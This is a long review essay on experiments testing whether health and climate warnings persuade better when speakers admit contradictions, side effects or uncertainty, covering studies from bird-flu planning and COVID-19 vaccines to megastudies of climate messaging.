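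She first interviewed 19 people in Georgia. Only three could say correctly what bird flu was and where it had appeared, and some did not see the contradiction on their own. Her experiment used 443 American adults from a panel that a research firm had recruited by dialling random telephone numbers. Each read an invented news article online that opened by comparing a pandemic's death toll with that of the attacks of September 11, 2001. Most of the articles then described the pandemic plan. In the one-sided version, officials gave both instructions without comment. In another, an official conceded that they "may seem contradictory" but said that this was the quickest way to get supplies to people. A longer version added his reasoning that ordinary life brings people into indirect contact with thousands of others, while staff could closely control a single visit to a clinic. A comparison group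 of 116 people instead read ten tips for avoiding colds and flu.

Hilyard searched the American press from the two weeks of the survey and found no coverage of bird flu or pandemic flu. Flu was therefore a low-salience risk in the ordinary sense, and such risks are rare in this research.

| Article | Trust in health officials (5–35) | Intention to stay home (3–21) | Intention to go to a distribution centre (3–21) |
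|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, contradiction ignored | 22.8 | 16.6 | 15.3 |
| Plan, contradiction admitted with a brief reason | 22.3 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Plan, contradiction admitted and answered at length | 22.5 | 16.6 | 16.0 |
| Hygiene tips only | 26.6 | 16.0 | 14.2 |

Admitting the contradiction made no significant difference to trust or to either intention, whether or not the official answered it at length. In the last column, the fully answered version scored about *d* = 0.18 higher than the one-sided version, close to the average gain of 0.16 that O'Keefe found for refutation. But with about 105 people per version, the confidence interval runs from roughly −0.09 to 0.45, so the experiment was too small to distinguish O'Keefe's average from zero. The fully answered version scored slightly lower than the one-sided version on trust, where candour might have been expected to help most.

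The people who read only hygiene tips trusted officials much more than those who read about the plan, by about 0.6 standard deviations. Hilyard suspected that the contradiction had damaged the officials' credibility. Yet readers of the one-sided version, which didn't mention the contradiction, trusted officials no more than the others who read about the plan. Either they noticed the contradiction themselves or they disliked something else in the plan, and neither admitting the contradiction nor explaining it restored trust. The tips were also simple and useful, which may have made the officials who gave them look better.

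Everyone then read comments from three invented critics, one of whom said it made no sense to keep people at home and then have them queue with hundreds of others. Afterwards, 59% said they would probably reconsider staying home, and half would reconsider going to a distribution centre. People who had already read the objection and the official's answer wavered as much as everyone else, although inoculation theory predicts that they would waver less.

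Hilyard also reversed the order of the two instructions in half of the articles, and this also had no effect. That result doesn't show whether a speaker should concede something at the beginning or the end, because the concession always came after both instructions.

### Admitting side effects before someone else does

Okuno and colleagues tested the same prediction in Japan with a more familiar objection. After a controversy over side effects of the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer, the Japanese government had stopped its national vaccination programme and coverage had fallen below 1%.

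In December 2020 the researchers asked 1,184 adults to imagine they were about to receive one of three vaccines: the usual flu injection, a nasal flu vaccine that Japan had not yet introduced, or a vaccine against an invented "novel severe infectious disease". A one-sided message described only the benefits. A two-sided message without refutation added that 15 to 30% of recipients have side effects. The version with refutation also explained that most side effects are mild and pass within days, and that serious ones are very rare. Everyone then read another message about side effects, which the researchers called an attack although they had adapted it from official health websites.

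Among the roughly 400 people who imagined the new disease, those who had read only about benefits became less willing to be vaccinated after the attack, while those who had read either two-sided message became more willing. Anxiety about side effects rose in the one-sided group and fell in the others. An agency that expects bad news about its vaccine would therefore do well to mention side effects beforehand.

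Surprisingly, the unanswered admission did about as well as the answered one, although O'Keefe's experiments suggest that it should have done worse than no admission at all. A plausible explanation is that the information about side effects was hardly damaging. Most people know that injections can cause a sore arm or a fever, and someone who has just read about a rate of 15 to 30% will not be shocked to read about side effects again a minute later. The researchers report that refutation had an advantage in how much regret people expected to feel, but their definitions of the two regret measures contradict the measures' names, so the result is hard to interpret. They also measured everything in one sitting, and someone who reads about side effects a month later may have forgotten the earlier message.

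An American experiment with television news had a less encouraging result. In *The effects of scientific messages and narratives about vaccination*, Kuru, Stecula and colleagues (2021) tested edited news clips about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine on 2,345 adults during the 2019 measles outbreak. In one clip, a mother said her son had suffered side effects and that she would not vaccinate her second child. In another, Anthony Fauci, director of the government's infectious disease institute, explained how contagious measles is and how safe the vaccine is. Some people saw the mother and then Fauci, and a comparison group watched a clip about aspirin.

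The Fauci clip alone lowered people's sense of the vaccine's risk compared with the aspirin clip, while the mother's clip alone did not change their views. When her clip came first, Fauci seemed to persuade people less on some measures, but not all. Because the mother spoke for herself and Fauci didn't reply to her, the sequence resembles an unanswered objection more than a speaker granting that doubt is reasonable. The researchers also had to shorten both clips to combine them, which gave Fauci less time. Still, the result suggests that beginning a warning with a vivid portrait of a sceptic could make it less persuasive.

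Refutation might also work by preventing anger. Jieyu Ding Featherstone and Jingwen Zhang tested this in *Feeling angry*, which Ellwood (2021) described in *Study suggests persuasive messaging can help counter vaccine misinformation by mitigating anger*. In 2018 they gave each of 609 people one of five texts. Two contained misinformation, claiming either that the government and drug companies had covered up the dangers of the MMR vaccine or that scientists disagreed about its safety. Two others each raised one of these claims and then refuted it with evidence, and the last was unrelated to vaccines.

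People who read a refutation were less angry and had more favorable attitudes toward vaccines than people who read the misinformation, and the difference in anger statistically accounted for part of the difference in attitudes. This comparison is limited support for refutation, because reading that officials have hidden the truth makes people angry, and reading that the claim is false makes them less so. Compared with people who read something unrelated, readers of the refutations had attitudes that were no worse. The study therefore shows that an agency can bring up a hostile claim and answer it without doing harm, which matters to speakers who fear planting doubts. It doesn't show that the agency gains anything by raising a claim its audience hasn't heard. The anger in the study was also about officials supposedly hiding the truth, whereas a validating opening would have to calm the anger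 of people who feel pressured by a warning.

### What candour costs and what it earns

Admitting a drawback may affect trust in the speaker and acceptance of the advice in opposite ways. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) examined calls for "radical transparency", the view that health authorities should disclose negative information even if fewer people accept the vaccine. The preregistered experiments had more than 13,000 participants, half Danish and half American, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Disclosing a vaccine's negative features made people less willing to accept it but more trusting of the health authorities.

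We should expect sensible readers to become less accepting of a vaccine after reading about its serious drawbacks. The vaccines were imaginary, so these readers were learning new facts about them. Kerr, Freeman and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* that the study did not include a group that read nothing. We therefore know how vague, positive and negative messages compare with one another, but not which of them changed people's existing opinions.

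In January 2021, Kerr and colleagues assigned 2,097 British adults to read one of four texts about the new COVID-19 vaccines or to read nothing. The frankest text included a table of trial results. It reported an efficacy of 95.5% for people under 65 and 86.2% for older people, and pain at the injection site in 90.1% of vaccinated volunteers, compared with 18.8% of those who received a dummy injection. None of the texts changed people's belief that the vaccines worked, their concern about side effects or their intention to be vaccinated. With about 420 people per group, the experiment could have missed a difference of around 0.13 standard deviations in either direction.

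A second experiment, with 2,217 people, tested messages that encouraged vaccination. Some included caveats about the vaccine's effectiveness and reminders to keep wearing masks and distancing afterwards. These additions did not make the vaccine sound useless, which health officials had worried about, and in some cases people thought the vaccine more effective after reading them. But the reminders did not make people more likely to plan to keep up those precautions.

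Together, the British and Danish-American results suggest that how much candour reduces vaccine acceptance depends mainly on what the speaker discloses. Mentioning that a vaccine with 95% protection can cause a sore arm does not measurably reduce acceptance, but disclosing a serious flaw does, which is probably appropriate.

It is less clear how much the extra trust increases compliance. Hilyard cites a 2006 experiment by Arora and Arora, who wrote fictitious newsletters on healthy eating and cancer. Two-sided newsletters made the source more credible but did not make people more likely to intend to follow the advice. Among Hilyard's own participants, trust in officials correlated at about 0.4 with intention to stay home and at 0.26 with intention to visit a distribution centre. As a rough estimate, if candour raised trust by 0.2 standard deviations and these correlations were wholly due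 to trust causing compliance, intentions would rise by about 0.08 and 0.05 standard deviations. The true gain would be smaller, because some of the correlation surely has other causes, such as a general willingness to follow rules.

The usual argument for candour is that the trust it earns makes an agency's later warnings more persuasive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an admission leads to two fewer vaccinations per hundred people this year, and that the resulting trust adds half a vaccination per hundred in each later campaign. The agency would make up the loss after four more campaigns. That could be worthwhile for a public health service but not in the middle of a deadly epidemic. However, an experiment that measures trust and acceptance minutes after people read a message can't show whether there is any later gain.

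Some evidence suggests that a lack of candour does lasting harm, but it comes from people's own accounts. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccination. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these 265 people, about 91% blamed incomprehensible communication and 61% said that important information had been missing, for example about harms and uncertainties. People who distrust vaccines for other reasons may blame officials afterwards. The most common complaint, that the messages were hard to understand, could also be addressed by clearer writing without admitting doubt.

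### Answers that changed nothing

The case for raising and answering objections assumes that those objections are what holds people back. Thorpe, Fagerlin and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating about COVID-19 vaccine development and safety*, had unusually good grounds for that assumption, because they had already asked the same people why they would refuse a vaccine. In that earlier survey round, 46% of those who gave a main reason thought the COVID-19 vaccine was riskier than the disease, and 21% distrusted the way companies had developed it. The researchers designed a one-page graphic for each concern, one comparing the risks of the vaccine with those of the disease and the other showing the decades of research behind the new technology.

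In March 2021, researchers tested the graphics on 361 unvaccinated Americans, many of them military veterans. On a 5-point scale of wanting the vaccine, people who saw no graphic averaged 3.83, and both groups that saw one averaged 3.61. The difference could easily be chance. The confidence intervals leave room for a loss of about 0.4 standard deviations but a gain of only about 0.1, so the graphics are unlikely to have helped even as much as refutation does on average. The results were the same among the 298 people who spent at least ten seconds on the page, and among the 86 who had said in December that they did not want the vaccine, although 86 people are too few to show much.

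The graphics answered people's concerns without first acknowledging them, and the experiment can't rule out that they failed for this reason. It does show that accurate information that addresses the reasons people give may not persuade them. In the same survey, people's intentions depended far more on whether they thought it important for adults to have the vaccine.

Xiao of Qingdao University and Su of Washington State University included the concerns in their messages, and their results don't fit well with the usual advice. The Communication Initiative's *Integrating Reasoned Action Approach and Message Sidedness in the Era of Misinformation* summarises their experiment with 251 adults who had not had the HPV vaccine. Participants were first asked about their misperceptions of the vaccine, then saw four Facebook posts that appeared to come from the CDC, the American health agency. The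 posts gave facts alone, facts with common false claims, or facts with the false claims and a rebuttal. A comparison group saw posts on other subjects.

The posts with rebuttals produced the most favourable attitudes, but the differences were not statistically significant overall. Rebuttals worked better for people with few misperceptions, while plain facts worked better for people with many. Sandman and Hovland would both have predicted the reverse, because people with objections are the ones who need to hear them addressed. Perhaps someone who already believes a false claim is pleased to see it on an official page and pays little attention to the correction. But with around 60 people in each group, this pattern could be due to chance, and it would need to be repeated in a much larger study before anyone should act on it.

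Kerr and colleagues describe a French experiment in which written answers did change minds. Altay and colleagues paid people to spend ten minutes with more than twenty pages of online questions and answers about COVID-19 vaccines, and let them choose which questions to open. These participants became more favourable to vaccines and more willing to have one than a control group. Nobody knows which answers they read. But they had far more time than Thorpe's participants, and they could look up their own doubts, whereas an agency that opens a warning by naming one doubt has to guess which doubt its readers have.

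### Doubting the danger and doubting the remedy

People can reject a warning because they doubt the danger or because they doubt the precaution. For example, one person may think that no flu pandemic will come, while another expects a pandemic but thinks that a hastily made vaccine would harm them. Most of the vaccine experiments concern the second kind of doubt.

In a Brazilian experiment reported in *Say it right*, Avelino-Silva, Ferreira-Silva and colleagues (2023) recruited 5,233 adults through social media and gave each of them one of four invented news articles about a new virus that causes meningitis in children. Two articles focused on the disease, including its death rate of about 50% among young children. The other two focused on a vaccine against it, citing studies with more than 10,000 people, protection of over 95%, and mild side effects in 10 to 15% of recipients. One article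 of each kind also told the story of Pedro, a four-year-old who survived the disease but lost his hearing.

| Article | Would take the vaccine |
|---|---|
| Disease | 84% |
| Disease, with Pedro's story | 87% |
| Vaccine | 88% |
| Vaccine, with Pedro's story | 91% |

The vaccine articles did better even though they said less about how terrible the disease is and mentioned side effects. About 15% of participants held sceptical views about vaccines, such as that healthy children don't need so many of them. Reading about the vaccine instead of the disease raised the share who said yes by about 8 percentage points among these sceptics and about 2 points among everyone else.

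Some of the gap may instead arise because people prefer a vaccine that others have tried. The disease articles described a vaccine still in development that would arrive within weeks, whereas the vaccine articles described campaigns already under way in several countries. The participants were mostly university graduates who had answered a university's appeal on social media, so the gains may be larger or smaller among Brazilians in general.

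Vaccine sceptics learned little from hearing how terrible meningitis is, which seems to suggest that speakers should address whichever part of the argument their audience doubts. By the same logic, a speaker facing people who doubt the danger should talk about the danger. The Communication Initiative similarly advises that information on the risk of catching COVID-19 may be an important part of the message for audiences who are emotionally disengaged or apathetic about vaccination.

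The experiments provide very little evidence on whether a speaker should acknowledge doubt about the danger before answering it, because the researchers almost always established the danger before participants read a message.

| Experiment | What readers might object to | Why the danger was not in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Hilyard | Contradictory instructions | The questions assumed a deadly pandemic |
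| Okuno and colleagues | Side effects | Participants imagined facing a severe new disease |
| Petersen and colleagues | Drawbacks of an imaginary vaccine | COVID-19 was already spreading |
| Kerr and colleagues | Side effects and limited protection | COVID-19 was already spreading |
| Avelino-Silva and colleagues | Safety of a new vaccine | Every article reported more than 500 deaths |
| Thorpe and colleagues | Risks of the vaccine compared with the disease; rushed development | Not fully settled |

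Thorpe and colleagues come nearest to testing doubt about a danger, since people who consider a vaccine riskier than COVID-19 may be overrating the vaccine or underrating the disease. Their comparison of the two risks made no difference. Hilyard asked participants what would prevent them from following the instructions and let them choose several answers. Money was the most common answer, at 42%, while about 39% chose the contradiction between the policies and only 6.5% said they were not concerned about a pandemic. But she had asked them to suppose that a deadly pandemic was under way, which removed the main reason people had for doubt in 2008.

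Experiments on admitting a vaccine's side effects probably make admitting doubts about the risk itself look more persuasive than it is. When a speaker admits that a vaccine causes fevers, the disease is as dangerous as before, so the listener still has a reason to want protection. But admitting that experts have predicted pandemics that never came weakens the listener's reason for paying attention to the rest of the warning. That doubt is also harder to answer, because a speaker can quote a vaccine's rate of side effects from a trial, but no trial can measure how likely a pandemic is next year. And the admission is more likely to be new to the listener, since nearly everyone knows that vaccines can have side effects and far fewer people know about the 1976 pandemic warning that proved wrong.

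The events of 1976 gave people reason to doubt both the risk and the remedy, since the forecast failed and the vaccine harmed some of the people who had it. A speaker can answer doubts about the vaccine by saying that it probably caused a serious nerve disorder in roughly one in 80,000 people who received it. To answer doubts about the risk, she has to explain why one virus differs from another and concede that the new forecast could also be wrong. Researchers could compare the two by telling some readers about the failed forecast and others about the vaccine's side effects, each with its answer, and then measuring both belief in a pandemic and willingness to be vaccinated.

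### Sympathy for people who are tired of precautions

In autumn 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization's European office published advice for governments on "pandemic fatigue", a gradual loss of motivation to follow protective measures. Among other things, it told governments to acknowledge and address the hardship people were experiencing. The office based this advice on existing research on behaviour and did not run its own experiment to test it.

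This fatigue differs from boredom with a remote risk. Someone who has spent eight months indoors may be convinced that the virus is dangerous and still be sick of the rules, so sympathy for the burden seems fitting. Someone bored by bird flu has borne no such burden and would be puzzled by a sentence about hardship.

In Hilyard's articles, an official acknowledges that staying away from others will put "a heavy emotional and financial strain on the public" before insisting that people do it anyway. Hilyard included this statement in every version of the plan, even the one-sided one, so her experiment doesn't test the effect of acknowledging hardship in a warning about a future pandemic.

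Her participants' answers also suggest why the word "address" matters in the European office's advice. Money was the obstacle they chose most often, and two of them wrote that people could stay at home that long only if the government suspended bills. An official who tells them he understands the strain has described their problem correctly, but they still have to pay the rent.

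## Climate warnings tested in experiments

The vaccine experiments almost always took the danger for granted. Researchers who study climate warnings can't, because some of their participants doubt the danger itself. Climate change is also slow, and much of its harm lies decades ahead. The doubt has also had organised backing. In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, the psychologist Lauren Howe describes what historians call "merchants of doubt", a handful of scientists who held off public concern by calling the science too uncertain to justify action. A speaker who grants that doubt is reasonable may sound as if she agrees with these scientists.

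### Admitting uncertainty about the danger

Howe and her colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Climate Change* in 2019 on whether scientists lose credibility by admitting uncertainty. Confident speakers are usually more persuasive, but people also know that nobody can predict the future exactly. For example, they don't expect tomorrow's temperature to match the forecast to the degree.

Giesbrecht's *Striking the Right Degree of Uncertainty for Communicating Global Warming Impacts* describes a 2013 survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults. Each person read one of six statements about sea level. The plainest said that scientists expect global warming to raise the oceans by about 4 feet over the next 100 years. Another added that the rise could be as much as 7 feet, and a third said that it could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7. The other three repeated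 these statements and added that storms would make the effects of the rising sea worse in unpredictable ways.

People who read the full range of predicted sea level rise were 7.9 percentage points more likely to report high trust in scientists than people who read only the 4-foot estimate, according to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019). They also considered sea level rise a more serious problem. When the passage about storms followed the range, the share reporting high trust was 4.9 points lower than with the 4-foot estimate alone. Giving only the worst case did not raise trust.

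A range expresses bounded uncertainty, because it tells readers how wrong the estimate could be. The storm passage added unbounded uncertainty by telling them that nobody can put a figure on the full damage. Howe and her colleagues suspect that the passage weakened the message by drawing attention back to the worst case. It may also have made the range look less useful, since readers who had just learned that the sea will rise by 1 to 7 feet then learned that these numbers don't capture the full damage. That would explain why the passage made no difference to people who had read the 4-foot estimate or only the worst case, since they had no complete range to lose confidence in. The passage also added alarm by describing surges as high as 20 feet suddenly flooding cities, but alarm alone can't account for the fall in trust, because the passage didn't lower trust in the other groups.

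If the groups were equal in size, fewer than 200 people read each statement, and the margin of error for a gap between two groups of that size can be as large as 10 points. The size of both effects is therefore quite uncertain. Stanford News reports that the pattern held across education levels and political parties, but an experiment this small could easily miss a difference between education levels or between parties.

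In late 2004, WHO similarly gave a range for the deaths in a flu pandemic and then announced that nobody could forecast the scale. Howe's results suggest that the announcement may have lost the agency some trust, and that a wider range might have been better.

Admitting uncertainty about the size of a danger concedes less to sceptics than opening with a validation of their doubt. The best case in Howe's range is a foot of sea-level rise, so even a reader who focuses on it has accepted that the sea will rise. For bird flu, the best case was that no pandemic would come, which is what the sceptics believed. A health agency could honestly give a range for the deaths in a pandemic, but that would not answer someone who doubts that there will be one.

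*Preregistration* (2026), the published plan for a large study of trust in climate scientists, reviews other research on admitting uncertainty and concludes that doing so seems to raise trust in science on average, though some studies found harm. It also describes an experiment in which people trusted a fictional virologist and a fictional climate scientist more when each acknowledged the limits of their knowledge. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* reports British experiments that found little sign that people interpret uncertainty to suit their politics. People's earlier attitudes to global warming affected their answers but not the effect of stating the uncertainty. However, those experiments concerned present facts, and people may find uncertainty about the future harder to tolerate.

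### Dire endings

Some climate communicators worry more about causing doubt by frightening people than about admitting doubt. The best-known evidence for this concern comes from Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer's 2011 paper, *Apocalypse Soon?* Many people believe that the world is basically fair and orderly. A future in which children suffer for what their grandparents did contradicts that belief, and Feinberg and Willer proposed that some people protect the belief by deciding that global warming isn't real.

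The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes a first experiment in which 97 Berkeley undergraduates rated statements such as "I believe that, by and large, people get what they deserve". They then read a news article that opened with facts from the United Nations' climate panel. Half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and the others read one that ended with possible solutions, such as technology to cut carbon emissions. Students who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming. Among those who believed strongly in a just world, the article with solutions lowered scepticism and the apocalyptic one raised it. Students with a weak belief did not react this way.

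The second experiment tried to create the belief that the world is just. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes how 45 people in 15 American cities unscrambled sentences. Half were given sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the rest were given sentences with the opposite meaning. They then answered questions about climate change, and the results were consistent with the explanation.

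An experiment with about 22 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about *d* = 0.8, four times the size of a typical difference between two messages. Small experiments that find a clear effect often overestimate its size. Feinberg and Willer, whose 2011 finding rests on 142 people, came to think that they had tested too few. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) proposed repeating the work with 6,860 participants, partly for that reason and partly because public opinion had shifted.

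Another weakness of the design is that one ending was both more frightening and less hopeful than the other, so we can't tell from the first experiment whether dire facts or the lack of a solution drives people to denial. Under Witte's model of fear appeals, the cause would be the missing solution, which a validating opening doesn't supply.

Evidence that dire climate messages work is also shaky. In *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated a 2018 experiment with the same materials and a similar sample. In the original, a threatening message had increased young adults' sense of risk, and both it and a humorous message had increased their intentions to become active. Neither main effect appeared again, according to *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. The humorous message still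 worked on people under 22.

*A Psychological and Linguistic Analysis of "The 2024 State of the Climate Report"* describes two studies of a bleak scientific assessment subtitled "Perilous Times on Planet Earth". The researchers found it difficult to shift attitudes or intentions with any version of the assessment, though a journalistic format with more language about what people can do produced modest gains among Democrats.

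### Useful doubt, fatalism and boredom

People can accept that the climate is changing and still be full of doubt about what will happen next. Marlon, Bloodhart and Ballew (2019) surveyed Americans about such doubts and hopes. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) gives examples of the statements they used:

| Outlook | Example of a statement |
|---|---|
| Constructive hope | "humanity will rise to the occasion" |
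| False hope | nature will take care of the problem |
| Constructive doubt | "most people are unwilling to take individual action" |
| Fatalistic doubt | "you can't fight Mother Nature" |

People with constructive hopes or constructive doubts were more willing to support climate policies and take political action, such as signing petitions or contacting officials, while people with false hopes or fatalistic doubts were less willing.

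This distinction helps a speaker who wants to make an honest concession. Agreeing that most people won't change their habits unless governments act makes her warning more urgent, but agreeing that nobody can fight nature gives her listeners a reason not to act. The same applies to bird flu. "You may doubt that the government is ready" supports keeping food in the house, whereas "you may doubt that a pandemic will ever happen" supports doing nothing.

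Marlon and colleagues suggest that communicators combine constructive hope with some constructive doubt, but their survey can't show that this would work, because it found only that certain opinions and intentions go together. Activism may have produced the doubt, for example if people collecting signatures learned that most others won't help. Or people who follow politics closely may both worry about inaction and sign more petitions. The survey also concentrated on people who already believed that climate change was happening, so it provides little evidence about how to approach those who don't.

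Petrescu-Mag, Petrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Climate change boredom*, surveyed a representative sample of Romanians and found that people who were more bored with climate change had weaker intentions to act on it. People's beliefs about climate change, their commitment to climate goals, their confidence in cooperation, their age and a few other characteristics accounted for about two-thirds of the differences in boredom. The researchers write that boredom "hindered" the intention to act, but people who don't intend to act may simply find the subject dull.

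Climate boredom has two proposed explanations, which call for different ways of opening a warning. People may have seen too many similar messages, or they may disengage to avoid feeling anxious and helpless. A speaker could sympathise with the first group for having heard it all before. The second group is closer to what Sandman calls denial, and such sympathy doesn't help with denial.

### The tournament in 63 countries

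Researchers have tested most climate messages one at a time, with different people and different questions, so nobody could say which worked best. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 strategies in a single experiment with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. Behavioural scientists had proposed and rated the strategies beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one strategy or to a comparison group that read a passage of literature.

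The researchers measured four outcomes: belief in climate change, support for policies such as carbon taxes, willingness to share a fact about emissions from meat and dairy on social media, and effort on a tedious number-sorting task. Participants could complete up to eight pages of the task, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

| Outcome | Average | Most successful strategy | Gain over the comparison group | How sceptics responded |
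|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief (0–100) | 85.7 | Making climate change feel close in place and time | 2.3 points | Several strategies helped even people below 35 |
| Policy support (0–100) | 72.2 | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | 2.6 points | The letter helped; most strategies did little; frightening information lowered support |
| Willing to share the fact | 57% | Frightening information about the consequences | 12.1 percentage points | Frightening information still increased sharing |
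| Pages completed (0–8) | 5.2 | None | None | More than half of the strategies lowered effort at every level of belief |

The gain in belief would be about 0.14 points on a 1-to-7 scale, which few people would notice in a conversation. The sample was large enough for the researchers to be confident that the gain was real, with a likely range of 1.6 to 2.9 points out of 100.

Frightening information produced the experiment's largest gain, an increase in people's willingness to post a climate fact, which takes little effort. But it also produced some of the worst results, lowering effort on the tree-planting task and reducing support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was below about 65. An agency that judged its campaign only by how often people shared it would consider it a success despite these effects.

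Making climate change feel near, asking people to picture their future selves and describing successful collective action all strengthened belief among sceptics, those who scored under 35. The gains were largest among the uncertain, perhaps because firm believers had little room to move up. But sceptics whose belief rose slightly did not usually become more willing to support policies against climate change. Appeals to join in with others reduced the firmest sceptics' willingness to share the fact by up to 12 points.

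The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how sceptical each person had been, instead of asking them before the message. This avoids alerting people to the subject, but it makes the results for sceptics less certain. There were also few sceptics to study, since average belief was 85.7.

The strategies that reduced tree planting were the ones that took longest, and people who had already spent several minutes writing a letter may have wanted to finish. When the researchers adjusted for time, five strategies increased tree planting, but they had not planned that analysis in advance, so the result is only suggestive. In another study, behavioural scientists and members of the public tried to predict the American results. The scientists did better on belief and policy support, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting, which is a reason to distrust confident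 advice about how to open a warning, whether it comes from scientists or consultants.

Vlasceanu and colleagues also built a website where anyone can look up the best strategy for a particular group of people. For instance, it shows that describing the scientific consensus raised policy support by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada. Romania had 411 participants, about 34 in each of the twelve experimental groups, and differences like these can easily arise by chance in groups that small.

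None of the eleven strategies relied on acknowledging people's doubt or weariness, so the tournament can't show how an opening that does this would rank. It does give an idea of how large an effect to expect. Experts picked the strategies from a larger set, most took minutes rather than seconds, and the best raised belief by 2.3 points.

### Larger American tests and the scientific consensus

*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten most-cited messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six strategies changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. The team had earlier tried to replicate the results of three highly cited strategies with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that they were persuasive.

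The messages worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans, although many of the theories behind such messages predict that wording that persuades one side will fail to persuade the other. The result agrees with O'Keefe and Hoeken's finding that sorting messages by audience seldom makes their effects dependable.

A simple statement that scientists agree on human-caused climate change had the largest effect on belief in rising temperatures, according to Reinhart and Pobis (2026) in *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*. Jan Voelkel compared such messages to physical therapy, which has to be repeated. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports a similar experiment with 10,527 people. Telling them about the consensus made their estimates of it more accurate (*d* = 0.47), but raised their own belief in climate change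 by only 0.06 to 0.10 and did not directly increase support for public action. Adding that scientists also consider climate change a crisis had no further effect.

The consensus message worked better on people who had not heard it before and on people who underestimated the agreement among climate scientists. The second group included people with less trust in those scientists and people on the political right. Doubters in this experiment responded more than others to a plain fact, even though no one first acknowledged their doubt. Familiarity seems to have been a greater obstacle than doubt, which suggests that a speaker facing a weary audience should look for a fact they haven't heard.

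Preparing people for sceptical arguments was less effective. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* describes six messages designed to protect belief in climate change against disinformation. None detectably raised that belief, and the researchers could rule out an effect as large as 0.20.

Voicing a sceptical claim may also make it more believable. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports that people find a claim more believable when they encounter it again, even if it contradicts what they think. A speaker who says "you may have heard that the climate has always changed" in order to answer that claim also repeats it. This effect is probably small compared with the benefit of a good answer.

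A few strategies did better when the aim was to mobilise people. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested 17 strategies on 31,324 Americans in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy*. The most consistently effective one gave efficacy information, by describing successful campaigns, and told people that taking part would make them happier. It raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. By contrast, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* found that showing people their own carbon footprint, a strategy that major environmental organisations promote widely, did not change their behaviour.

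### Working with the motive beneath the doubt

Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding, psychologists at the University of Queensland, proposed another way to approach sceptics in 2017. They argued that people who reject well-established science often do so because something else makes the conclusion unwelcome. They called these underlying motives "attitude roots", which include fears, political ideologies, financial interests and the wish to fit in with a group. If a man says that temperature records are unreliable because he is worried about higher taxes, better records won't help.

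Hornsey and Fielding recommend finding the root of a person's doubt and writing a message that agrees with that root. They compare this to jiu jitsu, a martial art in which a fighter uses the opponent's own force. For example, a speaker could present home solar panels as independence from the power company to someone who dislikes government interference.

A validating opening such as "You may doubt the climate models, and that is understandable" accepts the audience's doubt, while a message about solar panels and independence accepts their motive and doesn't mention the doubt. The speaker never has to call a mistaken belief reasonable, so she avoids the honesty problem that troubled Sandman's "donkey" script, and she doesn't introduce an objection to people who had none. But she has to guess the motive correctly. A constructed example for bird flu is "If you would rather not depend on the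 government in an emergency, decide now who will look after your children."

Psychologists had tested a message of this kind before Hornsey and Fielding named the approach. Feygina and colleagues reported that people who strongly wanted to defend the existing social order were more likely to deny environmental problems, but that this link disappeared when a message described protecting the environment as patriotic and as preserving the American way of life. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* reports an attempt to repeat the finding. Vlasceanu and colleagues tested a version of the message as one of eleven strategies, and it was not the best on any outcome. Messages about keeping America's land pure and sacred did better in Goldwert's study, where they increased advocacy even among Republicans. The approach has some support for particular messages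 but no reliable general advantage.

### Two messages that come closer to granting doubt

A plan published in April 2026 describes a study of trust in climate scientists. Two of the study's 20 messages resemble an opening that validates the audience's doubts. The organisers chose the messages from more than 100 proposals and planned to test them on Americans against neutral texts about neckties, baseball or dancing. They registered the design before collecting any data.

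One message, whose wording is in *Questionnaire*, concerns money. It first asks people how far they agree that everyone should meet the same standards of honesty, that corporations have too much influence on research, and that some powerful people push ideas out of self-interest. After thanking them and saying that many Americans care deeply about fairness, honesty and transparency, it asks whether climate scientists are paid to support certain policies. It answers that universities, government agencies and companies pay them ordinary salaries, and that the scientists who write the national climate assessment volunteer their time. It also concedes that the government funds climate research, then compares the amounts.

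This sequence praises the concern behind a suspicion and then answers the suspicion, so it draws as much on Hornsey and Fielding as on Sandman. It might work because people who have just endorsed fairness want to be fair to scientists. It might also backfire, because it asks them to agree that powerful people twist the truth for money just before mentioning a group they may already suspect. The German homeopathy experiments suggest that rating a statement commits people to it, which could make the warning either more or less persuasive here.

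In the other message, two former sceptics, the television meteorologist Jennifer Rukavina and the former Republican congressman Bob Inglis, explain how they changed their minds. This resembles Sandman's advice to admit "I used to think so too", with the advantage that these speakers can say it truthfully.

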